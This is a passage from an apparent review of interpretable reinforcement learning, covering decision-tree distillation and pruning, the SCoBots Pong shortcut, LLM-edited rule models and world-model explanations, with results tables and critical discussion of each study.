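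After unfolding, trees were simpler than neural networks when measured by computing time, which matched older studies in which people compared ordinary classifiers. When measured by size in bytes, a network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues take this as support for their proxies, but it shows only that the proxies agree with earlier beliefs about classifiers, not that a person could follow these policies. Computing time also differs from human effort, because a processor multiplies two long decimals almost as quickly as it compares them, while a person takes much longer to multiply them.

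The trade-off between reward and simplicity depended on the task. The simple policies almost always matched their experts on the classic control problems, but did worse on average on robots and Atari games. The form with the best balance was a tree in Pong and a small neural network in Lunar Lander. In Pong, simpler policies did better up to a point, perhaps because a small policy can't copy the expert's quirks. None of the 15 forms reached the target score in Seaquest, whose state has 180 features in this version, compared with 20 in Pong. The number of features was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. To avoid rewarding lucky runs, the researchers picked the best policy of each form and scored it again on 100 new episodes.

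A policy can reach the target score and still be much worse than its expert. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten experts from the same public collection into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Six of their results show the range:

| Task | Neural expert | Distilled tree |
|---|---:|---:|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
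| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The HalfCheetah tree exceeds the target of 3,000 that Kohler and colleagues set, but earns only 56% of the expert's reward. Ringer and Tokic attribute this shortfall to the limit on the number of leaves. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2024 report that INTERPRETER, whose distillation method they adopted, matched its expert on the same task. Both attempts failed on Walker2d. In LunarLander, the tree beat an expert that hadn't learned the task well, so it isn't clear that a tree would beat a good one.

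### Pruning a large tree

CART tends to use as many leaves as the limit allows. Ringer and Tokic found that even for CartPole, which needs only a handful of leaves, it grew a much larger tree when the limit was high enough. They therefore pruned the distilled trees afterwards and compared several ways of doing so. The simplest is to remove everything below a certain depth. Another is to stop splitting wherever nearly all the examples already have the same action.

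The method that did best on most tasks runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree to check the reward, because a node that the policy seldom visits may still prevent a crash. If the reward has dropped too far, the method restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately.

In one case, pruning cut a CartPole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of reward. Pruning had less consistent effects in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous thrust, where the tree scored 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126, 206.4 with 32 and 168.2 with 31. The 32-leaf tree has 3% of the original leaves and appears to solve the task, since its score is above the usual target of 200. But scores varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 91 to 157 for these four trees. Because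 the method tries many trees, an unusually high score may be partly due to luck. Kohler and colleagues' rule of scoring the chosen policy again on new episodes would help check for this.

### When does a tree stop being readable?

The trees in these studies vary greatly in size. Bastani and colleagues balanced a pole with a three-node tree, made up of one test and two actions. Their tree for HalfCheetah scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. Printed at one node per line and 50 lines per page, it would fill about 195 pages. They wanted trees that software could verify, and a large tree may still suit that purpose. However, Kohler and colleagues say that deep VIPER trees are not simulatable by a human reader.

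Nobody has established where the limit lies between three and 9,757 nodes, and node count may be the wrong measure. VIPER's 769-node Pong tree is at most 16 tests deep, so a person could trace any one decision in at most 16 steps. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) reports that NUDGE, an agent that plays Seaquest by logical rules, has only 16 rules but needs 23.56 checks per decision on average. NUDGE therefore has far fewer parts than the tree but takes more work per decision.

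The 2026 paper's own agent, NEXUS, uses two to four rules and an average of 2.5 to 3 checks per decision. According to the paper, this is well within the seven or so items that people can hold in working memory. However, the rules only choose among skills, which are neural networks that the count leaves out. An agent can therefore score very well on such a measure by leaving most of its decisions to the uncounted networks.

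A tree's size also doesn't show whether its tests are meaningful to a reader. Ringer and Tokic themselves doubt that the number of leaves is a sufficient measure, since people may find a larger tree easier to understand if its attributes are clear. In the human study in *ReShap*, participants follow a tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man using inputs such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". They could answer every question correctly by comparing numbers, without understanding why the agent made a particular move.

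*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses a similar test and records how quickly and accurately people infer the tree's action. Participants in each study see only one tree, so neither study can show how accuracy changes with size. A fair test of the proxies would give people trees of 10, 50 and 250 nodes for the same game, once with named features and once with numbered ones. If the names mattered more than the number of nodes, much of the effort spent on pruning would be misdirected.

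### Has the cost moved into the state description?

In Atari games, a decision tree with 64 nodes can often match a neural network if the state lists objects and the tree can compare their positions. This suggests that earlier trees were large because their inputs and tests were poorly suited to expressing simple relations, and that simpler trees lose little reward when the inputs and tests are suitable.

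The objection is that someone had to supply the policy's input features. INTERPRETER gets the positions of objects on the screen from a separate tool that reads the game's memory, which a robot looking at a real street can't do. VIPER's Pong expert worked from images, but its decision tree was given the ball's position and speed. Bastani and colleagues defend this for safety-critical systems because most verification needs the system described in such terms anyway. Their argument is reasonable for an aircraft, whose altimeter measures altitude directly, but weaker for a vehicle that has to work out what is around it from camera images.

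Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, measured what happens when an agent has to find the objects itself. Their agent follows a design called SCoBots, which passes information through layers of named objects and relations. One neural network learns to locate objects in the image without labelled examples, fixed formulas compute relations such as distance and speed, and a second network learns to act on them. A further method then turns that second network into if-then rules. The researchers compared learned objects with exact ones from the game's memory. These are the scores for the settings in which the complete agent did best:

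| Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neural network, exact objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Neural network, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, exact objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Neural network, raw images | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Boxing, switching from a neural policy to rules lowers the score by 1.8 points when the objects are exact. When the agent has to learn to find the objects, the neural policy's score drops by 28 points, and switching to rules lowers it by another 13.2. Testing only with exact objects would therefore suggest that making the policy readable barely reduces performance. In Pong, the rules score only slightly lower with learned objects than with exact ones. However, each figure averages only five episodes, and the Pong result is the best of four settings. The other three rule policies with learned objects all had negative scores.

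Even with exact objects, a designer has to choose which relations the policy receives. With the larger of the two networks tested, a shorter list of relations raised the rule policy's score in Pong from 4.8 to 15.0 but lowered it in Boxing from 91.2 to 67.2. The designer can't tell in advance which list will work, and trying both takes time that node counts don't include.

Object detection was worst in Skiing, where the learned detector labelled many trees as the player. With that error, a rule such as "if the player is left of the gate, steer right" would still look sensible, but the agent would be steering by the position of a tree.

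## Have interpretable policies exposed faults that other checks missed?

Researchers have trained neural networks on Atari games such as Pong since at least 2013. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. In 2024, a group that trained readable agents on Pong found that the agents followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and that ordinary neural agents also depended on the opponent. This is probably the best evidence so far that a readable policy can expose a fault that other checks missed, though it is less clear that finding the fault required one.

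### From pixels to a decision tree

The agents come from Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their design, SCoBots, is the one that Grandien and colleagues later combined with learned object detection. It adapts the concept bottleneck from image classification, where a model predicts a label $y$ only from the named concepts $c$ that it finds in an image $x$:

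$$x \to c \to y$$

For example, a bird classifier might have to identify features such as "red wing" and "short beak" before predicting the species. If it predicts the wrong species, a person can check whether it misidentified the features or predicted the wrong species from correct ones.

Such concepts usually describe one object at a time, but games depend on relations between objects. SCoBots therefore have two bottlenecks in a row, one for the objects on the screen and one for their relations. Each object has a class, a current and previous position, a size, a colour and an orientation. A small neural network learns to choose actions based on the relations, and VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree. Grandien and colleagues used if-then rules instead of a tree.

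The trees depend on the relations more than the networks do. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, scores fell noticeably in six of nine games for the trees but in only one for the networks.

People can intervene in two ways. They can prune the concepts, for instance by deleting an object or a relation, or they can build an extra reward out of them:

$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{g} \alpha_g \, g$$

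Here $g$ is the value of a relation and $\alpha_g$ sets how much that relation adds to or subtracts from the agent's reward. In Pong, a negative $\alpha$ on the vertical distance between paddle and ball rewards the agent for staying level with the ball. Agents that received either kind of help are called "guided".

The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games, with three training runs of 20 million frames for each type of agent, and compared them with ordinary neural networks that see the screen. Five of the games show how much the results vary:

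| Game | Random play | Human | Neural network | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as the neural networks in all nine games, but in Boxing only the unguided agents do. The guided ones scored 28 points less after the researchers pruned concepts they considered unimportant, including the boxers' previous positions. Grandien and colleagues' agents also did worse in Boxing with a shorter list of relations.

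### A shortcut in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues show the path that an unguided agent's tree took to one decision in Pong. The tree chose the move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, which would seem odd to anyone who knows the rules. The researchers then found that the opponent always follows the ball's height with a small delay. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%.

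This makes the opponent's paddle a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about. Suppose the ball is at height 100 and the opponent at 98. An agent that lines up its paddle with the opponent's is off by only two pixels and still returns the ball, because the paddle is 16 pixels tall. But if the opponent stops at 98 after hitting the ball, and the ball travels on to 150, the agent waits near 98 and misses.

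Two altered versions of Pong test for this. NoEnemy makes the opponent invisible, though it still plays, and LazyEnemy makes it stand still after returning the ball. Both the SCoBots and the neural networks trained on ordinary Pong fell to the level of random play in NoEnemy. Networks trained with DQN, a different standard algorithm, failed in a similar way.

Heat maps of the neural networks had not revealed the fault. They highlighted the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent, the three things a good player would watch. The opponent's paddle did affect the networks' choices, but the maps didn't show whether a network was aiming its shots past the opponent or using the opponent as a stand-in for the ball. The tree showed which comparison the agent was making.

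NoEnemy is a crude test, however, because even an agent that relied mainly on the ball could collapse if one of its usual inputs disappeared. LazyEnemy is more informative because every object stays visible and only the link between the opponent and the ball breaks. Kohler and colleagues report that many policies also fail in LazyEnemy.

Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents rely on the opponent's position rather than the ball's because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes its position less reliable. This makes sense for networks that take images as input, but it is less convincing for SCoBots, which in these experiments got object positions from the game's memory. The shortcut may be more useful to agents that have to find the objects themselves, since the learned extractor that Grandien and colleagues tested had particular trouble locating the ball in Pong.

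### Three ways to repair it

Delfosse and colleagues trained a new SCoBots agent to make the repair, though they write that they "simply remove" the opponent from the list of objects, which sounds like an edit to the finished agent. Kohler and colleagues, with Delfosse as joint first author, say that the repair meant retraining the neural expert with the opponent hidden. The SCoBots paper also lists a separate training time of 5 hours and 42 minutes for the guided Pong agent. The new agent scored about the same as the old one in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

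Editing the policy directly is quicker. The Pong program that Kohler and colleagues distilled used the opponent's height in one of its six tests. They replaced it with the ball's height and changed nothing else. Without retraining, the program played ordinary Pong as well as before and avoided the usual drop in performance in LazyEnemy. This edit corrected the faulty test, whereas their Seaquest edit added a new rule on top of the old program.

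The swap was unusually easy, though, because the ball's height and the opponent's have the same units and were almost equal throughout training. The test's threshold therefore still made sense for the ball. If the agent had relied on the background colour, for example, there would have been no obvious number to replace it with.

The third repair was a by-product of an attempt to give agents more frequent rewards. At the start of training, a Pong agent moves almost at random and wins a point only about once every 2,230 steps, so it has little to learn from. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for staying level with the ball, which cut this interval to about 820 steps. They observed that agents trained with this reward didn't rely on the opponent. The repair requires knowing where the ball is during training but not a readable policy, so it might work equally well for an ordinary neural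 network.

### Kangaroo and Skiing

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. She also gets points for punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch. They added a reward for moving up and for moving left or right, depending on the floor, which in effect gave the agents the route to the joey. The guided agents then completed the level every time.

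Anyone watching the game can find this fault without the tree, because the kangaroo never leaves the bottom floor. A readable policy might help explain why, but the main cause is the game's scoring, which a person can check without looking at the agent.

In Skiing, the agent loses points for every second it takes, but the reward for passing between pairs of flags comes only at the end of the run, so it is hard to learn which moves earned it. Delfosse and colleagues first tried a reward based on the agent's horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. They then added a reward for downhill speed, and the agent started to ski properly.

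They write that the guided agents reach human scores in Skiing, which is slightly generous. On their own scale, where random play is 0 and a human is 100, the guided agents get

$$100 \times \frac{-6530 - (-17098)}{-4336 - (-17098)} \approx 83$$

This is still much better than the unguided agents and the neural networks, which did worse than random play. But only the guided agents received the extra rewards, and a neural network trained with the same rewards might have improved just as much. The Kangaroo comparison has the same weakness. Named concepts made the new rewards easy to write, but the first reward tried in Skiing was still a bad one.

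### Would another check have found the Pong fault?

The readable agent took the same shortcut as the opaque ones, so building an agent from named concepts didn't prevent the fault. Its tree described only that agent, so reading it couldn't show that the neural networks had the fault too. The researchers learned that by hiding the opponent, an idea that came from the tree.

The researchers could have found the fault in Pong without reading the policy. Only three objects move in the game, so they could have hidden each one in turn, and one of those three tests is the one that made the agents' performance collapse. Hiding the ball would be even more revealing, since an agent that ignores it should keep playing well. Other researchers had already found a similar fault by altering a game, without reading a policy. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent is supposed to reach a coin, which was always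 at the end of the level during training. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when the coin was moved, agents still ran to the end of the level.

On the other hand, researchers had been able to hide the opponent in Pong for years, yet Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as previously unknown. People tend to run a test when they suspect something, and here the tree gave them a reason to. Reading the tree may also save more work in complicated games. A game with 20 objects has 20 ways to hide one and 190 ways to hide two, and hiding an object shows that the agent depends on it but not how. But trees for complicated games are also larger, and nobody has measured whether reading trees or hiding objects gets harder faster.

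The Pong fault was also easy to spot because the list of concepts happened to include the vertical distance between the two paddles. A tree built from raw positions would have needed many tests to compare the paddles' heights, making the comparison harder to notice.

The exact object positions also helped. Delfosse and colleagues tried training with imperfect positions, hiding each object 5% of the time and shifting positions at random, typically by about three pixels. Agents learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But these were the neural versions, and the test measured their scores, not whether a person could still spot a shortcut in a decision tree. Random errors are also easier to handle than the systematic ones that a learned extractor makes, such as labelling trees in Skiing as the player. If an extractor sometimes labelled the ball as the opponent, a decision tree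 that followed the ball could look as if it had the Pong fault.

### Repairs by people who didn't build the agent

In all these cases, the researchers who built the agents also found the faults, chose the repairs and decided what counted as success. They knew the games and their own methods well. Giving the agent to someone else is a harder test. Trivedi and colleagues did this when they asked three people to edit LEAPS programs for the simulated robot Karel.

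Trivedi and colleagues report average gains of 97.1% with up to three changes and 125% with up to five. The 125% figure is high largely because of the four-corners task, where the original program scored very low. Without that task, the second average would be 53%.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people can find hidden faults. Trivedi and colleagues chose programs with poor scores and asked people to improve them, so participants knew something was wrong, whereas the agent in Pong had a good score. To match the Pong case more closely, researchers could give people a mix of sound programs and programs that score well through a shortcut, then ask which ones will fail when the grid changes.

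### Rules revised by a language model

Reading and editing rules takes time, and a language model could do some of that work. Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026) built agents that work this way in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*. The language model proposes changes to an "explicit symbolic behavioral model" (ESBM) but doesn't play the game itself. The ESBM contains named facts about the screen, weighted rules for choosing actions, short routines for multi-step tasks, and predictions about what actions will do.

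Each rule adds weight to an action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose one rule in Seaquest gives "up" a weight of 3 when oxygen is low, and two others give "fire" weights of 2 and 0.5 when an enemy is in front of the submarine and close by. If all three apply, "up" has a total of 3 and "fire" has 2.5, so the submarine surfaces. Anyone who thinks this is the wrong decision can see which weights produced it.

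After each round of play, the system looks for gaps in the ESBM. It generates questions, such as what will happen if the submarine keeps diving, and gives credit only for correct answers that cite supporting evidence, such as a rule or a recorded event. It also runs probes, which restore a saved moment of the game, carry out a short series of actions, and compare the outcome with the ESBM's prediction. The language model then proposes a small change based on the failures.

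A separate check determines whether the change is kept. It uses four measures: the game score and accuracy on the questions, the predictions of recorded events, and the probes. Normally, at least one must improve by a set amount and none may fall by more than a set tolerance. A change that corrects a false prediction can therefore be kept even if it doesn't immediately raise the score. In principle, the check could also catch an agent that scores well for the wrong reasons, which a check on score alone would miss.

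Shindo and colleagues compared this system with a version that revises its rules using only the game score. The full system did better in all three main games, by 7% in Kangaroo, 39% in Seaquest and 91% in King Kong. In the last two, scores varied so much between runs that the size of the advantage is uncertain. The final ESBMs gave correct answers, backed by evidence, to between 73% and 95% of the questions. They were less accurate at predicting what would happen if the agent acted differently, at 61%, 55% and 38%, although a decision tree trained to make the same predictions was correct only 21%, 17% and 14% of the time.

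The results suggest that explicit rules help a language model that edits them, but they don't show that the rules would help an engineer, because no person had to understand them in this experiment. The language model's training data may also have included information about these games, so a good edit to the Seaquest rules may reflect that data instead of the rules themselves. Kohler and colleagues raised the same concern about language models that explain policies.

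### Recovery in altered games

Shindo and colleagues also tested what happens when a game changes after training. They made the monkeys faster in Kangaroo, the oxygen run out sooner in Seaquest and the bombs faster in King Kong. They compared the ESBMs with neural agents trained by PPO, a standard algorithm, and let both adapt to the altered game for 20,000 frames in each of five runs. The scores are fractions of what each agent had earned in the original game:

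| Change | PPO, at first | PPO, adapted | ESBM, at first | ESBM, adapted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kangaroo, faster monkeys | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Seaquest, faster oxygen loss | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| King Kong, faster bombs | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The explicit agents lost less at first and recovered more, but they were still fragile, losing between 29% and 39% of their scores before adapting.

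The short practice period favoured the ESBM, because PPO learns through many small adjustments and 20,000 frames is a thousandth of the 20 million that Delfosse and colleagues used to train their agents. The test shows that a language model can revise rules from little experience, but not that a neural agent would stay behind with more. The PPO agents were also weak to begin with. In the original Seaquest, they averaged 524 points, against 11,716 for the ESBM. Because the recovery test leaves out the version that revises its rules by score alone, it can't show whether the questions and probes helped with recovery.

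The LazyEnemy change in Pong breaks the link between a misleading cue and the ball, so a drop in score suggests that the agent relied on the cue. But faster monkeys make the game harder even for an agent that understands it perfectly, so a lower score may only reflect the added difficulty.

In the original Kangaroo results, the ESBM scored 104,010 points, compared with 3,800 for PPO, but it may have found a better way to exploit the scoring fault that Delfosse and colleagues had tried to repair. Shindo and colleagues stop each game after 20,000 frames because some policies never finish and would otherwise keep collecting points, a particular problem in Kangaroo. For this game, they report the score and answers about routes and hazards, but not how often the kangaroo reaches her joey. Someone could read the agent's explicit rules to find out whether it exploits the fault, but watching it play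 for a few minutes would probably be quicker.

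## Does an agent's world model help people find out why it failed?

Watching an agent play shows what it did but not what it expected to happen. An agent with a world model predicts what will happen, and someone who could see those predictions might be able to tell whether it failed because of a bad prediction or a bad choice. But the best-known world models are neural networks, which, unlike world models written as program code, have no entry like "bridge success: 0.9" to look up.

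### How a neural world model produces a picture

DreamerV3 is a standard example. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, report that it outperforms specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings. It also learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without examples from human players. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes its world model as six neural networks, which do the following at each time step $t$:

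1. The sequence model updates a memory from the previous memory, the previous image code and the last action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. The dynamics predictor uses the memory alone to guess the code of the image that is about to arrive, $\hat{z}_t$.
3. The encoder receives the actual image $x_t$ and turns it, together with the memory, into the code $z_t$.
4. The decoder turns the memory and the code back into a picture, $\hat{x}_t$.
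5. The last two networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

To imagine the future, the agent skips step 3 and uses its guess in place of the real code. It can then predict many steps ahead without receiving new images.

A person can't read the code itself. *RolloutFaith* tests a version of DreamerV3 whose code has 32 variables with 16 categories each, which allows about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ different codes. Training determines what the categories stand for, and nobody labels them, so "variable 7 is in category 12" could mean a tree, part of a tree, or nothing in particular.

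The decoder is there mainly to help with training. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), making the model rebuild each image forces all the information about the image through the hidden state. The decoder can also turn an imagined state into a picture, so people can look at the model's predictions even though they can't read its state. *MuDreamer* proposes a world model that learns without rebuilding images, and people would have to train a decoder separately to see pictures from a model like that.

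But the policy never uses these pictures. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) points out that DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences of internal states, not on pixels. A picture can therefore leave out something the policy depends on. *RolloutFaith* dropped its plan to include Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, because its ball detector found no ball in any of the 1,992 frames that DreamerV3 predicted. Someone looking at those frames couldn't tell whether the agent had lost track of the ball or the decoder had just failed to draw it.

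### What would the agent have needed to see?

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help people who can't retrain an agent but can change its surroundings. Suppose a warehouse robot drives past a pallet that its user wanted it to pick up. It would be more useful for the user to know what would have made the robot pick it up than what would have happened if it had. An ordinary world model can predict the second, but the user already knows that.

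Singh and colleagues therefore added a *reverse world model* to DreamerV3. It trains on the same recordings as the ordinary model, but in reverse order and without the rewards, so it learns to predict the state that came before a given action and result. Given "pick up" and a picture of the robot holding the pallet, it generates a picture of the moment before, which the user can compare with what was actually there.

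Singh and colleagues describe the result as the state in which the agent would have chosen the wanted action. Bayes' rule shows how far that holds:

$$P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;d(s_t)$$

The first term on the right is the chance that the action leads from the earlier state to the wanted result. The second is how often the agent took that action in that state during training, which makes the picture depend on the policy. The third is how often the agent was in that state, so the picture also tends to show whatever was common in training. If every pallet in training was blue, the picture will show a blue pallet even if the robot ignores colour. Researchers could test whether the robot uses colour by repainting a pallet and watching what it does, but the paper reports no such test.

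### Four failures in a virtual kitchen

Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on 70 people recruited online, randomly assigning 37 to see them and 33 to a control group. Each participant watched four videos of an agent trying to make coffee in a small grid world based on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The recipes used ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. In each video, the researchers had changed something in the kitchen, and the agent failed or took an inefficient route.

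Both groups also got four snapshots from each video, one from the moment the agent went off course and three from random moments. The explanation group saw each snapshot next to the reverse world model's picture of what the agent expected. Participants then had to name the change by picking one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, which gives a 1-in-16 chance of guessing correctly. These are the shares of correct answers:

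| Change to the kitchen | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The differences are large, and each is statistically significant. The explanation group spent about as long on each video as the control group (3.55 minutes against 3.68) and reported a lower mental workload and more satisfaction with the error reports.

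The pictures helped least when the missing object wasn't part of the recipe. This case was the most like the Pong fault that Delfosse and colleagues found, because the agent had come to depend on something irrelevant to the task. Only ten of the 37 people with pictures identified the change, compared with one of the 33 without. Perhaps participants noticed that the object was missing but dismissed its absence because the recipe didn't call for it.

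The explanation group also gave higher trust ratings, but the published results don't separate trust in the agent from trust in the error reports. One questionnaire item reads "I am wary of the tool", so some participants may have been rating the reports, which did help them. If they were rating the agent, the higher trust is worrying, since everyone had just watched it go wrong four times.

### What the kitchen study leaves out

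Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted each agent by training it in a single kitchen that never changed. The picture of what the agent expected was therefore in effect a picture of that kitchen, and participants could compare it with the altered kitchen to see what had changed. An ordinary photograph of the unaltered kitchen might have helped just as much, but no group received one. The study therefore shows that people benefit from seeing the normal situation, but not whether they need a world model to generate it.

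The pictures would be more useful for an agent trained in thousands of different kitchens, because no single photograph could show what a normal kitchen looks like. They would also be harder to generate. Singh and colleagues note that the reverse model depends on how well the agent and its world model have been trained, and that world models tend to lose information about the environment that doesn't matter to the policy. Failures often happen in situations that were rare in training, where these predictions are likely to be worst. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied these "what if" explanations to agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

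The task was also easier than debugging in several ways. The researchers had already chosen the action the agent should have taken and the moment when it went wrong. Participants picked from short lists instead of proposing a cause themselves. They were also looking for a change in the kitchen, whereas an engineer would say the real fault was that the agent was too brittle to cope with the change.

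Nobody in the study tried to repair anything. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could steer an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but say they didn't study this directly. A natural next experiment would be to let participants move one object, run the agent again and see whether it makes the coffee.

### Checking predictions against the rules of a game

DreamerV3 uses its world model to train a policy, so a bad prediction affects the agent's actions only indirectly. Other agents use theirs to choose each move. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) studies one that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game with two lanes and a base at each end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, each player buys buildings, which produce troops that march automatically towards an enemy base.

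The agent has three learned parts. One predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, another picks out promising purchases, and the third estimates the chance of winning. The agent combines them in a search tree that looks two moves ahead. The states in the tree are readable because they consist of named quantities, such as the health of each base and the number of troops in each quarter of a lane. Lam and colleagues say that their method wouldn't work for agents such as MuZero, which search over learned states that people can't interpret.

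A single tree can contain over 1,200 predicted transitions, far more than anyone would want to read. Lam and colleagues therefore built a tool called C4RL, which lets a person describe something that should never happen and then finds every place where the agent predicted it. Their rules come in three types:

- *Static rules* check one state. For example, a player can't have troops of a certain kind without a building that produces them.
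- *Transition rules* compare a state with the next one. For example, a base can't regain health.
- *Symmetry rules* compare two versions of the same situation. For example, swapping the top and bottom lanes should swap the predictions too.

Readers of the bridge robot's model needed a log of past crossings to notice that 0.9 was wrong. These rules work without a log because they detect predictions that are impossible under the rules of the game. They can't detect predictions that are possible but wrong.

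Some of the agent's developers tried the tool on one game that the agent had lost, although it usually won 80% to 90% of its games against other learned agents. In 26,540 of the 103,520 predicted transitions, the enemy's top base regained more than five points of health. The tool also found 663 predicted states that contained troops called immortals but no building to produce them. The same check for banelings, a cheaper troop, found only two such states. The developers suspect that the agent had seen too few immortals in training, which is a useful lead, but they don't report retraining the agent to test it.

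Lam and colleagues then gave the tool to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the agent. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules. They wrote 126, of which 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that would be suspicious but not impossible, and 16 were mistaken. About 70% of the 110 usable rules were original rather than variations on the examples provided.

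One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly by checking the upper and lower limits of a few quantities. Another wrote only 13, but they covered ten of the 15 kinds of error that Lam and colleagues distinguished. Students often wrote a rule for one lane or player and then repeated it for the others, which the software could do for them. The most common kind of rule checked for nonsensical predictions of winning or losing. One student's check showed that the agent still predicted a chance of winning after its base had been destroyed.

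This is good evidence that people can find errors in a readable world model they didn't build, but weaker evidence that they can find out why an agent failed. Lam and colleagues counted the rules students wrote, not the separate flaws those rules exposed, and had no control group working without the tool.

They also don't show that the flaws caused the agent to lose. Suppose the model wrongly adds ten points to the enemy's health after every possible purchase. The purchases may still rank in the same order, in which case the agent makes the same choice as it would without the error. If the model adds the ten points after only one of the purchases, the agent could reject the best move. A count of violations doesn't distinguish between these errors. To tell them apart, someone would have to correct the prediction, rerun the search and see whether the agent's move changes.

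### Does a correction last?

Even making the correction is difficult in a neural world model. An engineer can overwrite part of the internal state, but the model builds each prediction on the previous one, so the correction may fade or turn into a new error. *RolloutFaith* measures this for DreamerV3 and two other neural world models: STORM, which keeps its history in a transformer, and DIAMOND, which generates each frame directly as an image.

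In each trial, the model makes four predictions on its own, receives one correction while making the fifth, then continues alone for eight more steps. A second run uses the same actions and random numbers but receives no correction. The researchers score the predicted pictures from both runs against what really happened.

They first tried a nearly ideal correction, replacing part of the model's state with the values that the real images would have produced. This tests whether a good correction lasts, but it isn't a practical repair because it requires knowing the right answer. In one example from CoinRun, it raised STORM's accuracy at predicting terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps after the edit, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, still above the uncorrected run's 61.3%.

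The researchers picked this example because it clearly shows a repair followed by a decline. The average effects are smaller. The table gives the improvement over the uncorrected run in percentage points, with the best of ten practical editing methods in the last column. Each game has its own measure of accuracy, so the figures are comparable only within a game.

| Model and task | Ideal correction, at the edit | Ideal correction, next eight steps | Best practical method, next eight steps |
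|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

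The ideal correction still helped over the next eight steps in every case, although in six of the nine its average benefit over those steps was smaller than at the edit. The practical methods have to estimate the correction. The best of them helped more than the ideal correction for DreamerV3 in Cartpole and recovered just over half of its benefit for DIAMOND in CoinRun and STORM in Crafter, but less than a third in the other six cases. Of 90 combinations of method, model and task, 68 did worse on new episodes or levels than on those used for tuning, including 25 that went from helping to doing harm. The methods learned from at most 36 examples per task, so more data might improve them.

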